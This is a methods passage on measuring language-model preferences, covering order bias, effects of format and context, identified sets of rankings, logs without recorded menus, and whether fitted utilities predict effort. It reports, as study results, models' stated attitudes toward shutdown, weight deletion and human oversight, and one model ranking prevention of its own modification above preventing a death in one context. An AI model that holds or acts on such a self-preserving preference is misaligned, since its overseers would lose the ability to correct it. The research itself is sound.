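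The shares should depend on what the evaluator wants to learn. To compare categories, the evaluator can replace most of the close pairs with random pairs from different categories. To find the model's favourites, the evaluator should draw the close pairs from the top of the ranking. If the evaluator will use the results to predict choices from larger menus, some of the held-out menus should be that large. If it matters which tasks the model would accept, "decline" should be one of the 100 options. The active rounds will then tend to pair "decline" with tasks the model only just accepts or refuses, where the model's answers are most informative.

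## How wording, order and question format change the ranking

Apart from the reversed orders, all 2,000 answers in the plan for 100 options come from one question with one wording. Suppose the model takes "recommend a product" to mean advertising, and avoids the task for that reason. Its fitted score then has three parts:

measured utility = intended utility + error from the question + random error

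More repeats and more pairs reduce random error, but not the error caused by the question's wording or format, which affects every menu that contains the task. Checking for cycles and testing the fit on held-out menus don't reveal this error. If it lowers one option by the same amount in every pair, it acts exactly like a lower utility, so it causes no cycles and the fit predicts new pairs just as well. The evaluator has to change the question to detect it.

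### Separating position from preference

The easiest change is to reverse the order of the options. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add a position term *b* to the Bradley-Terry model. If P is the probability that the model picks *x* over *y*, then

ln(P / (1 − P)) = *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) + *b* when *x* comes first, and *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) − *b* when *x* comes second

A positive position effect *b* makes a model more likely to pick the first option. Suppose a model picks explaining over troubleshooting 88% of the time when explaining comes first, and 50% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds of picking explaining are about 2 and 0. Half their sum gives a utility gap of 1, and half their difference gives *b* = 1. Without the position effect, the model would pick explaining 73% of the time.

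Averaging the two percentages gives 69%, which is close. The average is much less accurate when the bias is strong. With *b* = 3 and a utility gap of 1, the model picks the better option 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 55%, which implies a gap of only 0.2. Two such gaps should add up to 0.4, but a true gap of 2 would appear as 0.54. Cai and colleagues point out that Bradley-Terry generally can't fit such averages. Averaging still puts the right option ahead in each pair. To measure how far ahead it is, an evaluator should fit the position term or, as Buchanan and Foster did, average the log-odds.

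The evaluator can estimate *b* without reversing every pair if the comparison graph is connected and has a loop with a nonzero order total. To calculate this total, the evaluator goes round the loop, adding 1 for each pair that lists the current option first and subtracting 1 for each pair that lists it second. The utilities cancel around the loop, leaving *b* times the total, so a nonzero total identifies *b*. One pair shown in both orders is enough, and so is any loop with an odd number of pairs, because an odd number of +1s and −1s can't add up to zero.

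The five pairs that each set a task against "decline" contain no loop. If "decline" always comes second and the advantage of being listed first, *b*, is 1, a task that ranks half a unit below declining will win 62% of the time and look acceptable.

This method assumes that *b* is the same for every pair, but sensitivity to order varies with the task and the difficulty of the comparison, according to earlier work cited by Cai and colleagues. Reversing every pair is therefore safer, and reversing some pairs from every category is the minimum.

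Order bias differs between models, so no standard correction would suit them all. In *BayesJudge* (2026), models compared summaries in both orders. Reversing the order changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 cases, and in 794 of them it picked whichever summary came second both times. DeepSeek V4 Flash changed its verdict in only 142 cases, picking the summary shown second both times in 68 and the one shown first both times in 38. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests models as judges of advertising in chatbot answers, found that most of its eight judges favoured the second version but Llama 4 Maverick favoured the first. These models were judging text, so the size of the bias may be different when models choose tasks.

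*LLMAdBench* reports how often swapping the order changes the verdict, along with a fitted order term. Both are useful because a model that answers at random will often change its verdict after a swap but have an order term close to zero.

Position matters most when the two options have similar utility. If the utility gap is smaller than the position bias *b*, the model usually picks whichever option is in the favoured position. GPT-4o's tendency to answer "A" when choosing between a car and $3,000 therefore shows that the gap was small compared with its position bias, but not that the gap was zero.

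For larger menus, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) recommends using a set of orders that puts each option in each position equally often. With six options, six rotations of the list do this, so the evaluator doesn't need to run all 720 possible orders. However, *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) found that balancing positions this way doesn't necessarily make the preferences between pairs of items stable. The evaluator should also check whether the winner changes from one order to the next.

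### One set of outcomes in five formats

An error from the format has no mirror image that would cancel it, so the evaluator has to compare different kinds of question. Hung did this with 15 outcomes that bear on a model's own situation, such as shutdown, repetitive work and memory between conversations. Eight models answered about each outcome in five formats, with five repeats, which gave 11,400 answers:

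- a forced choice between two described states of the world
- a prediction of which state the model would choose
- a points game, like the one Mikaelson and colleagues used, where taking the most points has a consequence graded in numbers
- a similar game with the consequence graded in words
- a direct question about the rate at which the model would trade one outcome for another

Hung converted the answers to scores on a common scale, where a higher score meant more willingness to accept the outcome. The main analysis required a score in every cell, so Hung excluded three models with missing scores. Hermes 3 reached the output limit in 32% of its responses. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18% of the questions and answered zero to every scored question about trade rates. Llama 3.1 70B also had missing scores. The analysis covered the remaining five models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi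 K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The analysis divides the variance in the scores among its sources:

| What varies | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| The order of outcomes common to all models and formats | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Changes in that order from format to format, common to all models | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Differences between models that hold in every format | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Differences between models that change with the format | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
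| Differences between repeats | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

The two rows about differences between models sum to 0.2242, of which 0.1963 (87.6%) changes with the format. Noise can inflate this percentage, so Hung also simulated 200 studies of the same size in which the format had no effect. In those simulations, the percentage averaged 28% and reached at most 44%.

Similar formats gave similar results. Averaged over all eight models, scores from forced choices and predicted choices had a correlation of 0.99, and scores from the numerical and verbal games had a correlation of 0.86. But forced-choice scores had a correlation of 0.01 with scores from the numerical game and −0.29 with those from the verbal game. An evaluator who used only forced and predicted choices would have missed this disagreement.

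### Where the estimate of 38 formats comes from

The generalisability coefficient is the share of the variation in average scores that a new set of formats and repeats would reproduce. For *k* formats with *r* repeats each, Hung's variances give

G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/*k* + 0.3279/(*kr*))

Hung's design has *k* = 5 and *r* = 5, so G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.0393 + 0.0131) = 0.348. A common standard for decisions about an individual case is 0.80. To reach it, the two error terms must add up to at most a quarter of 0.0279, or about 0.00698. With five repeats they add up to 0.2619/*k*, so *k* must be at least 0.2619/0.00698, or about 37.5, which means 38 formats.

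Extra repeats can't make up for the missing formats. With five formats, even unlimited repeats would raise G only to 0.42, because the term 0.1963/5 doesn't depend on *r*. With one format, the limit is 0.12.

The figure of 38 formats is rough because, under the usual assumptions of this kind of analysis, the variance of 0.0279 has a standard error of about 0.016. Raising the variance by one standard error changes the answer to about 24 formats, and lowering it by one changes the answer to about 88.

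The coefficient also covers only differences between models. An evaluator who wants a single model's ranking can count the order all models share as part of the signal, but must then count the changes between formats that all models share as error. The signal becomes 0.1883 + 0.0279 = 0.2162, and the error from formats becomes 0.3124 + 0.1963 = 0.5087. The same calculation gives a coefficient of 0.65 for Hung's design. Reaching 0.80 would take about 11 formats, which is fewer than 38 but still far more than most studies use.

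There are other reasons for caution. Hung worked alone during a short research sprint in August 2026 and collected the answers in 102 minutes through one service. Hung planned a behavioural task but didn't build it, so all five formats rely on models' stated answers. Hung also wrote the favourable wording for the verbal game, and acknowledges that a reversed scale there could explain the negative correlation. A reversed scale wouldn't explain the main result of 87.6%, because that figure stayed between 81% and 93% when Hung removed any one format.

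A harder problem is that the formats may measure different things. In a forced choice, the model picks which of two states it prefers, while its score in the points game may partly reflect how closely it follows the instruction to collect points. In that case, both scores could be accurate and still disagree. Averaging 38 such formats would give a stable number, but it would be unclear which disposition that number described. The estimate also treats the five formats as a random sample of all possible ones, although two pairs were near duplicates.

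When Hung analysed each outcome separately, some results were more stable than the average. Human oversight had a coefficient of 0.89, which means that differences between the models on this outcome mostly stayed the same when the format changed. Four outcomes had a coefficient of zero, including deletion of the model's weights and the ability to leave a distressing conversation. The study couldn't find stable differences between models on these four, but this doesn't mean that models are indifferent to them.

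### The task around the question

Even within one format, a model's choices can depend on the task it is doing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A fifth, neutral context contained only the question. The 50 outcomes ranged from receiving $1 to nuclear war. Each model made 122,500 choices, seeing every pair ten times in each order in all five contexts, and could reason briefly before each choice.

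The overall ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. This is partly because many of the comparisons are easy, such as choosing between nuclear war and a small sum of money. The order within a category was less stable. For outcomes about saving lives in different regions, the correlation between the two least similar contexts was 0.71 on average.

Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates between outcomes by setting the utility of "no change" to zero in every context and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. The rates in two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

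The larger figure probably overstates the effect of context. The largest of five estimates will exceed the smallest even if they differ only by sampling error, and a ratio can double when a utility close to zero changes slightly. But context did matter more than incidental changes to the prompt. In a related experiment, Llama 3.3 70B chose between countries on questions such as which has better "vibes". Its choices differed significantly in 37% of comparisons between contexts, 10% between paraphrases, and 5% between temperatures. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the significance level used.

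Testing a few paraphrases therefore gives little assurance about other contexts. This also applies to the neutral question, which is itself a context and often gave results further from the others than average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing its own modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions in the school essay context, but in none of them in the neutral, news and Reddit contexts.

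These changes may not be errors. A model writing a school essay may choose what suits the essay, or its preferences may depend on the context. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, an evaluator who wants to predict behaviour in school essays should use the choices made in that context, because averaging over all five contexts would make the prediction worse.

### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

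Asking people to choose between options and asking them to price each one can also give opposite rankings. Suppose one gamble has an 80% chance of $4 and another has a 20% chance of $16. Both are worth $3.20 on average. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people often choose the safer gamble in such a pair but ask a higher price for the riskier one. One explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so naming one draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning.

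Language models can do the same. In a preliminary experiment with four recent models and 28 pairs of gambles, the models' choices disagreed with the prices they gave 48% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 31% at the highest. The most common disagreement was the same one people show.

Two noisy answers will sometimes disagree by chance, so the evaluator should compare how often the model gives each answer. If a model chooses the safer gamble in 80% of trials but prices it higher in only 40%, its choices and prices must disagree at least 40% of the time, however they are paired. This lower bound averaged 27% in the experiment even at the highest reasoning settings, so noise doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

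Finding a switching point from the model's choices is therefore safer than asking the model to name it. Prices are still worth collecting if the model will set prices when people use it.

### When the model misreads the menu

A model might overlook or misunderstand an option, although we have assumed so far that a model choosing explaining over sorting considered both tasks. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, study a chooser that turns each menu *S* into a set I(*S*) and picks the highest-ranked option in that set. I(*S*) can leave out options on the menu and include others that are not on it. If the model picks explaining from {explain, sort}, it may prefer explaining or may never have considered sorting, so one choice from one pair is little evidence of a preference.

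Kops and Tsakas assume that when one menu contains another, the model considers everything on the larger menu that it considered on the smaller one. Suppose it picks *y* from the smaller menu and *x* from the larger one. It considered *y* on both menus, so it must rank *x* above *y*. They prove that the choices reveal only rankings of this kind and those that follow from them by transitivity.

One of their examples has three options, which can stand for explaining, troubleshooting and sorting, ranked in that order. The model misreads explaining as troubleshooting, troubleshooting as sorting, and sorting as explaining:

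| Menu | What the model considers | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| {explain} | troubleshoot | troubleshoot |
| {troubleshoot} | sort | sort |
| {sort} | explain | explain |
| {explain, troubleshoot} | troubleshoot, sort | troubleshoot |
| {troubleshoot, sort} | sort, explain | explain |
| {explain, sort} | troubleshoot, explain | explain |
| all three | all three | explain |

Taken at face value, the choice from {explain, troubleshoot} wrongly ranks troubleshooting above explaining. The switch to explaining on the full menu gives the correct order of these two. The other two pairs lead to the same choice as the full menu, so they add no information, and sorting could still be anywhere in the ranking.

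The menus with one option determine where sorting ranks. The model picks sorting from {troubleshoot}, but it picks troubleshooting from {explain, troubleshoot}, which contains that menu. So troubleshooting ranks above sorting, which completes the ranking.

A menu with only one option shows what the model takes that option to be. Such a menu is useful even when the model reads everything correctly. If the model picks sorting from {sort} and explaining from {explain, sort}, it must have considered sorting in the pair and still preferred explaining. With six options, six one-option menus are enough to make the choices from all fifteen pairs evidence of preference.

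All of this depends on the assumption about larger menus, and *Attention Overload* (Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) assumes nearly the opposite. It assumes that adding options to a menu can make an existing option less likely to be noticed but never more likely, which fits evidence about people. Suppose again that the model picks troubleshooting from {explain, troubleshoot} and explaining from all three. If it noticed explaining on the longer menu, then under this assumption it also noticed it in the pair, where it picked troubleshooting. Troubleshooting would then rank above explaining, so the same two answers support opposite rankings under the two assumptions.

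Cattaneo and colleagues' assumption also applies to choice frequencies. Suppose a model picks troubleshooting 40% of the time from the pair and 55% of the time from all three options. It must notice troubleshooting at least 55% of the time on the longer menu and so, by the assumption, at least that often in the pair. In at least 15% of trials with the pair, it therefore notices troubleshooting but picks explaining, so explaining ranks higher.

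The first assumption seems to fit better when a model misunderstands a task, and the second when it skips items in a long list. The evaluator can find out which is happening by having the model restate the options in its own words before choosing, at least on a sample of menus. Both problems are probably rare on short menus of clearly different tasks.

Single-option menus don't catch every misunderstanding. A model that thinks "recommend a product" means advertising will still give that answer when it is the only option. To find this error, evaluators have to describe the task differently.

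### Dividing questions between new menus and new formats

Hung's variances show what an evaluator gains by spreading a fixed number of runs over more formats. Each run covers all the outcomes once, and the total below is always 25 runs per model:

| Formats | Repeats of each | Coefficient for one model's ranking | Coefficient for differences between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
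| 5 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

Repeating a format is worthwhile only because new formats take effort to write and check. If preparing one takes as much effort as *c* extra runs, the best number of runs per format for one model's ranking is √(*c* × 0.3279/0.5087), or about 0.8√*c*. This gives two or three runs when *c* is 10 and eight when *c* is 100.

New formats can't replace the menus that identify the ranking, because each format still needs a connected set of comparisons. But the evaluator doesn't have to test every option in every format. In the plan for 100 options, a reasonable division is to keep about 1,500 of the 2,000 answers for the original question and use the rest as follows:

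1. Pick 20 options from across the fitted ranking.
2. Link them with two random rings, as in the original plan. That makes 40 pairs, or 80 answers with both orders.
3. Ask these pairs again with two new sets of descriptions and in two deployment contexts, which takes 320 answers.
4. Measure the same 20 options in two formats of a different kind, such as gambles and a points game, with 80 answers each.

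Most of the 480 answers should come from pairs of nearly equal options, because a change of format is most likely to reverse their order. Eighty answers per version are enough to check whether the broad order of the 20 options holds, but too few to measure the gaps between individual options.

If the ranking stays the same, the evaluator can use any further questions to test new menus in the original format. If it changes with the descriptions, rewording one option at a time will show which description is responsible. If it changes with the context, the evaluator should report a ranking for each context. If different kinds of format give different rankings, adding more menus in any of them won't resolve the disagreement, and the evaluator should rely on the format closest to the behaviour they want to predict. For example, to predict which tasks a model will take on, the evaluator should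 use choices where the model then has to do the task it picks.

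## What can be concluded from few choices

An evaluator with only a few answers usually can't identify a single ranking. They can instead report the identified set, which contains every ranking consistent with those answers, and say which conclusions hold for all rankings in the set and which hold for only some.

### Reporting the identified set

Suppose the evaluator asks three questions about the five tasks and "decline":

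- From the full menu, the model picks "explain a concept".
- From "troubleshoot a fault" and "decline", it picks troubleshooting.
- From "sort a list" and "decline", it declines.

The first answer leaves 120 rankings. The choices from the two pairs put troubleshooting above declining and declining above sorting. This is one of the six possible orders of those three options, so 120/6 = 20 rankings remain.

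| Statement | Remaining rankings that agree |
|---|---|
| Explaining is the favourite | 20 of 20 |
| Troubleshooting is acceptable | 20 |
| Sorting is not acceptable | 20 |
| Troubleshooting ranks above sorting | 20 |
| Troubleshooting ranks above moral judgement | 15 |
| Troubleshooting is second | 12 |
| Sorting is last | 12 |
| Moral judgement is acceptable | 10 |

The choices identify the first four statements. The evaluator never offered troubleshooting and sorting together, but their order follows by transitivity. The three answers determine the model's preference in eight of the fifteen pairs. They show that explaining and troubleshooting are acceptable and sorting is not, but they don't show whether moral judgement and recommending are acceptable, so the model would accept two, three or four of the five tasks.

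The answers rule out some rankings but don't show which of the remaining 20 are more likely. Troubleshooting is second in 12 of them, but this gives it a 60% chance of being second only if the evaluator treats all 20 as equally likely. Such an assumption about the model is known as a prior. An evaluator who relies on the low scores of recommendations and ethical judgements in Wang and colleagues' study might treat each of the eight rankings with one of those tasks in second place as a tenth as likely as each of the other twelve. The chance that troubleshooting is second would then be 94%. If each of the eight were instead three times as likely as each of the other twelve, the chance would be 33%.

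An evaluator who treats all possibilities as equally likely must still choose which possibilities to count. The chance that exactly three tasks are acceptable is 40% if the 20 rankings are equally likely, 50% if the four possible sets of acceptable tasks are equally likely, and 33% if the number of acceptable tasks is equally likely to be two, three or four. An evaluator who reports a probability should therefore state the prior, and perhaps show how the figure changes under another reasonable one.

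The identified set is also guaranteed to contain the model's true ranking only if the answers are right. If each of the three answers has an independent 10% chance of contradicting that ranking, there is a 27% chance that at least one does, which excludes the true ranking from the 20 in the set. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer reduces the 27% to under 3%.

### Finite choices over a continuous range

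Some options vary continuously, such as the length of an answer, an amount of money or the probability in a gamble, so no suite can include them all. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) show in *Preference Identification* that a preference can fit many choices and still be far from the true one.

Suppose the options are answers of up to 1,000 words, and the model picks the longer answer in every pair. A utility that rises steadily with length fits these choices. So does a utility that takes the same values at the tested lengths but swings up and down across the whole scale between each tested length and the next. As the evaluator tests more lengths, these swings get closer together. Near any two lengths, the second utility then ranks some pairs of lengths one way and other pairs the opposite way. In this sense, the preference it represents approaches total indifference, even though the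 model picked the longer answer every time.

Chambers and colleagues prove that this can happen whatever continuous preference produced the choices. The difficulty arises because the evaluator has only finitely many answers. If the evaluator knew how the model ranked an infinite set of options that came arbitrarily close to every possible option, continuity alone would determine the rest of its preference.

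Monotonicity solves the problem. Suppose the plates of eggs and bacon are now measured in grams, and more of both is always better. A subject prefers plate *x*, with 200 g of eggs and 50 g of bacon, to plate *y*, with 100 g of each. The experimenter hasn't offered her this pair, but has offered a plate slightly worse than *x* (195 g and 48 g) and one slightly better than *y* (104 g and 103 g), and she picked the first. Any monotonic estimate consistent with this choice ranks *x* above the plate she picked and *y* below the one she rejected, so it must rank *x* above *y*. If her preference is continuous, small enough changes to the plates don't reverse it, so for any two plates between which she has a strict preference, the experimenter eventually offers a pair that reveals it in this way.

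For amounts of goods, the estimates are certain to converge on the true preference under these conditions:

- The true preference and every estimate are continuous and monotonic.
- The tested options come arbitrarily close to every possible option.
- The experimenter eventually offers every pair of tested options.

This holds even if picking *x* over *y* shows only that *x* is at least as good as *y*. The result therefore suits forced choices, where a model must pick one option even if it is indifferent. For lotteries over money, Chambers and colleagues prove convergence only when the choices also reveal ties.

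An evaluator of language models can use this result when the options have an agreed order, such as amounts of money or numbers of lives. The evaluator may also be able to check that a model's preferences follow that order. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, models chose between outcomes such as saving one or 60 giant pandas. Within each species, religion or nationality, the fitted utility rose almost perfectly with the number saved (average rank correlation 0.9998). But explaining and troubleshooting have no agreed order. Chambers and colleagues make a similar point about lotteries over different kinds of object, where monotonicity would require everyone to rank the objects the same way.

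The earlier method of finding a switching point by halving a range of probabilities also relies on monotonicity. If the model takes a gamble with a 50% chance of the better task, the evaluator can skip testing higher chances only by assuming that a higher chance is never worse.

Even with monotonicity, these theorems describe what happens in the limit, not how many questions are needed for a close estimate. Utilities are also harder to recover than rankings. Doubling every utility leaves the ranking unchanged, so if each new fit doubled the scale, the ranking could converge while the utilities grew without limit. Chambers and colleagues show only that the utility functions can be chosen so that they converge.

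### When nobody recorded the menus

Choices from ordinary use come with less information than choices from a designed test, where the evaluator sets the menus. Suppose an AI agent picks its next job from a queue, and the log lists only the jobs it picked. It picked explaining half the time, troubleshooting a quarter of the time and sorting a quarter of the time. Each time, the queue held explaining alone, explaining and troubleshooting, or all three, but nobody recorded which.

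Epstein and Patel (2024), in *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved*, use an example with these menus and shares and ask which mixtures of rankings could have produced the choices. The model picked explaining most often, but explaining could still be its least favourite job. A model that always ranks sorting first, troubleshooting second and explaining last would produce the same log if the queue held explaining alone half the time, explaining and troubleshooting a quarter of the time, and all three a quarter of the time.

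We can still conclude from the log that rankings with sorting first must account for at least a quarter of the choices, because the agent can pick sorting only from the full queue, and only when it ranks sorting first. Epstein and Patel turn this kind of reasoning into a complete list of inequalities, one for each set *K* of options. The combined share of rankings that lead to a choice in *K* from every possible menu can't exceed the share of observed choices that fall in *K*.

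They also allow for partial knowledge of the menus. For example, an evaluator might be confident that, whatever the ranking, the queue held all three jobs at least 90% of the time. Applying their inequalities to the log gives these bounds:

| What the evaluator knows about the queue | Share of rankings with explaining first | Share with explaining above troubleshooting |
|---|---|---|
| It held one of the three menus | 0–50% | 0–75% |
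| It never held explaining alone | 0–50% | 50–75% |
| It held all three jobs at least 90% of the time | 44–50% | 44–75% |
| It always held all three jobs | 50% | 50–75% |

Even rough knowledge of the menus can therefore help a lot, though which knowledge helps most depends on the question. If we know that the agent always had at least two jobs to choose from, we can tell that it ranks explaining above troubleshooting at least half the time, but not whether explaining is ever its favourite.

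Assuming that menus don't depend on the ranking can narrow the bounds further. In another of Epstein and Patel's examples, translated to tasks, explaining always ranks first and the only unknown is how often troubleshooting ranks above sorting. Any menu of two or three tasks can occur, and the model picks each task a third of the time. It picks troubleshooting or sorting only when explaining is missing, so every such choice comes from the menu with just those two. If that menu is equally common under both rankings, each ranking must have a share of one half. Without this assumption, the ranking that puts troubleshooting above sorting can have any share from one third to two thirds. Its share would be two thirds, for instance, if the menu appeared half the time under that ranking and every time under the other.

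### When menus depend on the expected choice

Recording the menus doesn't fully solve the problem if whoever set them was trying to predict the choice. Kai Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, gives the example of a food-delivery platform. Half its customers prefer Aki, a sushi restaurant, and half prefer Bella Napoli, a pizzeria. A third restaurant, Chiyo, sells expensive sushi that nobody orders. The platform shows Aki and Bella Napoli to every customer, but it shows Chiyo to 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers.

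Every customer follows a fixed ranking of the restaurants, but the two menus go to different groups of customers. Among customers who see two restaurants, 10% order from Aki, compared with 90% of those who see all three. If the same mix of customers saw both menus, adding Chiyo could not increase Aki's share.

Kai Wang proves that selection of this kind can explain any choice data, so a reversal in usage logs is not evidence that the choosers lack rankings. But this explanation doesn't apply to a designed test like PrefGraph's, because the evaluator sets the menus in advance.

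For a single model, selection matters if both its ranking of the options and the menus it is offered change with the context. A coding product might offer mostly troubleshooting tasks and also have a system prompt that makes the model favour them. An evaluator who pooled this product's logs with a teaching product's could mistake a difference between the products for an effect of the menus.

The choices still give bounds if the evaluator also knows how often each menu appeared. In the restaurant example, half the customers see each menu, so all the orders divide as follows:

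| Menu | Aki | Bella Napoli | Chiyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aki and Bella Napoli | 5% | 45% | – |
| All three | 45% | 5% | 0% |

Let *M* be a menu and *x* an option on it. Kai Wang's bounds on the share of customers who would pick *x* if everyone saw *M* are simple sums:

- **Lower bound:** the share of all orders in which someone picked *x* from a menu that contained everything on *M*.
- **Upper bound:** 100% minus the share of all orders in which *x* was available but someone picked another option on *M*.

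If everyone saw only Aki and Bella Napoli, Aki's share would be exactly 50%, because its lower bound (5 + 45) and upper bound (100 − 45 − 5) are both 50%. If everyone saw all three, Aki's share would be between 45% and 50%, because the 5% who picked Aki from the short menu might have picked Chiyo if they had seen it. Adding Chiyo therefore can't have raised Aki's share.

The bounds also cover menus that nobody saw, but they can be very wide. If everyone had to choose between Bella Napoli and Chiyo, Bella Napoli's share could be anything from 5% to 100%. The range is this wide because the sushi lovers all picked Aki, which doesn't show how they rank the other two, and most of the pizza lovers never saw Chiyo.

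Data from several cities can give exact answers. Let *g* be the share of sushi lovers who see the short menu and *h* the share of pizza lovers who do. In the first city, 5% of all orders are for Aki from the short menu and 45% are for Bella Napoli from it. Dividing by *g* and *h* gives the sizes of the two groups, which must add up to the whole city:

0.05/*g* + 0.45/*h* = 1

One equation can't determine two unknowns. Suppose that in a second city, 80% of customers are sushi lovers and the same two shares of orders are 8% and 18%. Then 0.08/*g* + 0.18/*h* = 1, and the only solution to both equations is *g* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.9. The evaluator can then work out how many customers prefer each restaurant in both cities.

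This method requires at least as many cities as there are options on the menu, and the cities must have sufficiently different mixes of customers. The platform must also use the same rule in every city, and that rule must depend only on each customer's predicted choice from that menu. Companies often run different experiments in different places, in which case the rule would not be the same everywhere. An evaluator who controls part of a deployment can more easily assign menus at random for a small share of requests and analyse those separately.

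### How two choices can predict many others

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well an AI could predict people's choices from very little information. In their experiment, 267 people chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. They went on to make 13 more choices, which Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict from different information about them:

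| Information about the person | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| Their written instructions | 71% |
| Two hard choices, or two "behavioural" ones | About the same as with instructions |
| All 13 earlier choices | 74% |

In the easy pairs, one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher expected value. The hard pairs were closer or more complicated, and the behavioural pairs tested for patterns like the Allais paradox. Easy choices probably helped less because people mostly agree on them. Given all 13 earlier choices, Claude correctly predicted 99% of the later easy choices but only about 70% of the others.

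Two well-chosen answers therefore let Claude predict a person's choices about as well as the person's own written instructions did. But much of that accuracy came from what Claude already knew. With no information about the person, Claude reached 65%, compared with 50% for random guessing and 71% with the written instructions. Claude's prior knowledge thus accounts for 15 of the 21 percentage points by which the instructions beat guessing. Two answers to two-way questions can sort people into at most four groups, so everything else in the prediction has to come from Claude's knowledge of how people choose and of the lotteries themselves.

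The instructions also did worse than they could have. When Claude wrote a description from each person's 13 choices, predictions based on that text were right 73% of the time, about as often as predictions from the choices themselves. This suggests that text can carry the information but people find it hard to put their preferences into words. The difficulty was greater for people who showed more Allais-type patterns. With each additional pattern, accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points for predictions from instructions, compared with 2.6 for predictions from choices.

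This experiment measured people's preferences and used the AI only to predict them, so it doesn't show that two choices would reveal as much about a language model. An evaluator could try something similar by giving the predictor data on how other models rank the same tasks. They should also report how accurate the predictor is before it sees any answers from the model under test, because only the improvement over that baseline comes from the model's own choices.

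The later lotteries also resembled the earlier ones. The easy and hard pairs were mostly small variations on the first set, or the same lotteries with prizes ten times as large. The experiment therefore tested predictions of similar choices in the same format.

### Predicting new pairs, new formats and other behaviour

Preference estimates that predict choices between new pairs of options may fail in a new format, as Hung's comparison of forced choices with points games suggests. They may also fail to predict behaviour that involves no choice between the options. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests whether preferences predict this kind of behaviour.

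The paper fitted utilities for seven models in four domains (religions, animal species, countries and political policies), and all 28 fits passed its 85% threshold. Judged by accuracy on the 5% of pairs held out in each domain, the utilities were very good, with an average of 94.4% and a low of 88.9%.

The researchers then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's work won. For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for one from the bottom third. Three other models judged which piece was better without seeing the outcomes.

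If the models had worked harder for outcomes they preferred, their work for those outcomes should have won more often. It won 51.2% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Neither larger utility gaps nor letting the models reason before writing essays made a clear difference.

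The judges could detect better work when there was some. The researchers ran the same kind of comparison with other changes to the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in the description of the model's role | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The appeal for effort gave a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. The effect of harmful outcomes shows that the models didn't simply ignore the sponsor. But they may not have believed that winning would bring about the outcome, in which case even a strong preference would give them no reason to work harder.

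The result is good evidence against a large effect of these preferences on writing quality in the seven models, which did not include the latest frontier systems. It is weaker evidence about other behaviour. The paper suggests that seemingly misaligned preferences are "not necessarily a safety concern", but a preference could affect which action a model takes without affecting how well it writes. The paper cites a study by Slama and colleagues in which preferences matched models' donation advice and refusals, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Evaluators should therefore test how well preferences predict the specific behaviour they are interested in, such as advice or effort.

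### Wording that thin data justify

An accurate report names the choices, the format and any assumption that the conclusion needs. The examples below use results from this section.

| Evidence | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| One choice from the full menu and two pairs | "If it follows a ranking, the model's favourite is explaining. It would accept troubleshooting but not sorting. We don't know whether it would accept moral judgement." | "The model ranks troubleshooting second." |
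| 12 of the 20 remaining rankings agree | "If we treat the remaining rankings as equally likely, there is a 60% chance that troubleshooting is second." | "The data show a 60% chance that troubleshooting is second." |
| Longer answers win every tested pair | "The model picked the longer answer in every pair we tried. If it always prefers more length, this extends to lengths we didn't test." | "The model prefers longer answers at every length." |
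| A log without menus | "Half the jobs the agent picked were explanations." | "Explaining is the agent's favourite job." |
| A log in which menus may depend on the expected choice | "If every request had offered this menu, between 45% and 50% of the choices would have gone to this option." | "Adding the third option made this one more popular." |
| 94% accuracy on held-out pairs | "The utilities predict new forced choices between similar outcomes." | "The model will work harder for outcomes with higher utility." |
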